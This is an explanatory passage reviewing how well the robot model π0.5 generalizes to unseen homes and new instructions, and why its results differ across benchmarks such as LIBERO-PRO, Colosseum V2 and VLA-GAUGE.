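The best evidence that a robot model can do more than repeat demonstrations comes from π0.5. Black and colleagues tested it in three real homes absent from its training data, where they asked it to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. They ran ten trials per task in each home, many lasting two to five minutes. The robot consistently made progress in all three homes and did about as well as in the mock rooms used for controlled comparisons.

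The training data included all of the tasks, but every home had its own layout, furniture and objects, so a movement copied from another kitchen would have missed the sink. The scores give credit for partial success. With four dishes, for example, the robot gets a point for each one it picks up and another for each one it puts in the sink. The robot had persistent trouble with some unfamiliar drawer handles, and sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away.

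Black and colleagues trained versions of a robot model on household recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places, using the same number of different examples each time. Performance in new rooms generally improved with the number of places. With 104 places, the robot did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test rooms. Both did much worse without earlier training on other robots and tasks.

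In another test, the instruction alone determined the right action. In two kitchens where it hadn't been trained, the robot faced five objects and had to move the one named, which was always further away than the others. A robot that couldn't interpret the instruction would choose correctly about 20% of the time at most. The rate of correct choices rose steadily with the number of places where the robot had been trained, but more slowly for kinds of object absent from the robot data, such as a funnel and safety goggles.

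### Why the results disagree

The home tests and the LIBERO-PRO tests both used the π0.5 model, but with different weights. The home version had trained on recordings from about 100 homes. The LIBERO version had trained further on demonstrations in which the movement for each instruction barely varied. Chen and colleagues' real-arm experiment is the clearest evidence that this further training matters, because all the versions it compared started from the same π0.5 weights and had the same number of demonstrations.

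The base model also can't explain the disagreement about rewording instructions, since both results are for π0.5. Rewording barely lowered its success rate on LIBERO-PRO but cut it by nearly two thirds on the two-armed tasks of Colosseum V2. The two benchmarks used different tasks and different rewordings, and the version tested on Colosseum V2 had not learned its tasks well to begin with.

Some of the gaps come from different definitions. Chen and colleagues report 96% for π0.5 on familiar tasks, meaning tasks the model trained on. Xiao and colleagues report 64.1% for what they call in-distribution tasks, which are new tasks built to the same patterns as the training tasks.

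Comparisons within one test are better evidence of differences between models. π0.5 beat GR00T-N1.7 by 27% to 1% when objects swapped places in LIBERO-PRO, and beat the earlier GR00T 1.5 by 57.0% to 14.2% in VLA-GAUGE. But differences in training may explain part of the LIBERO-PRO gap. π0.5 was trained on all four suites together, while GR00T-N1.7 had a separate version for each, so each version saw fewer kinds of scene and instruction.
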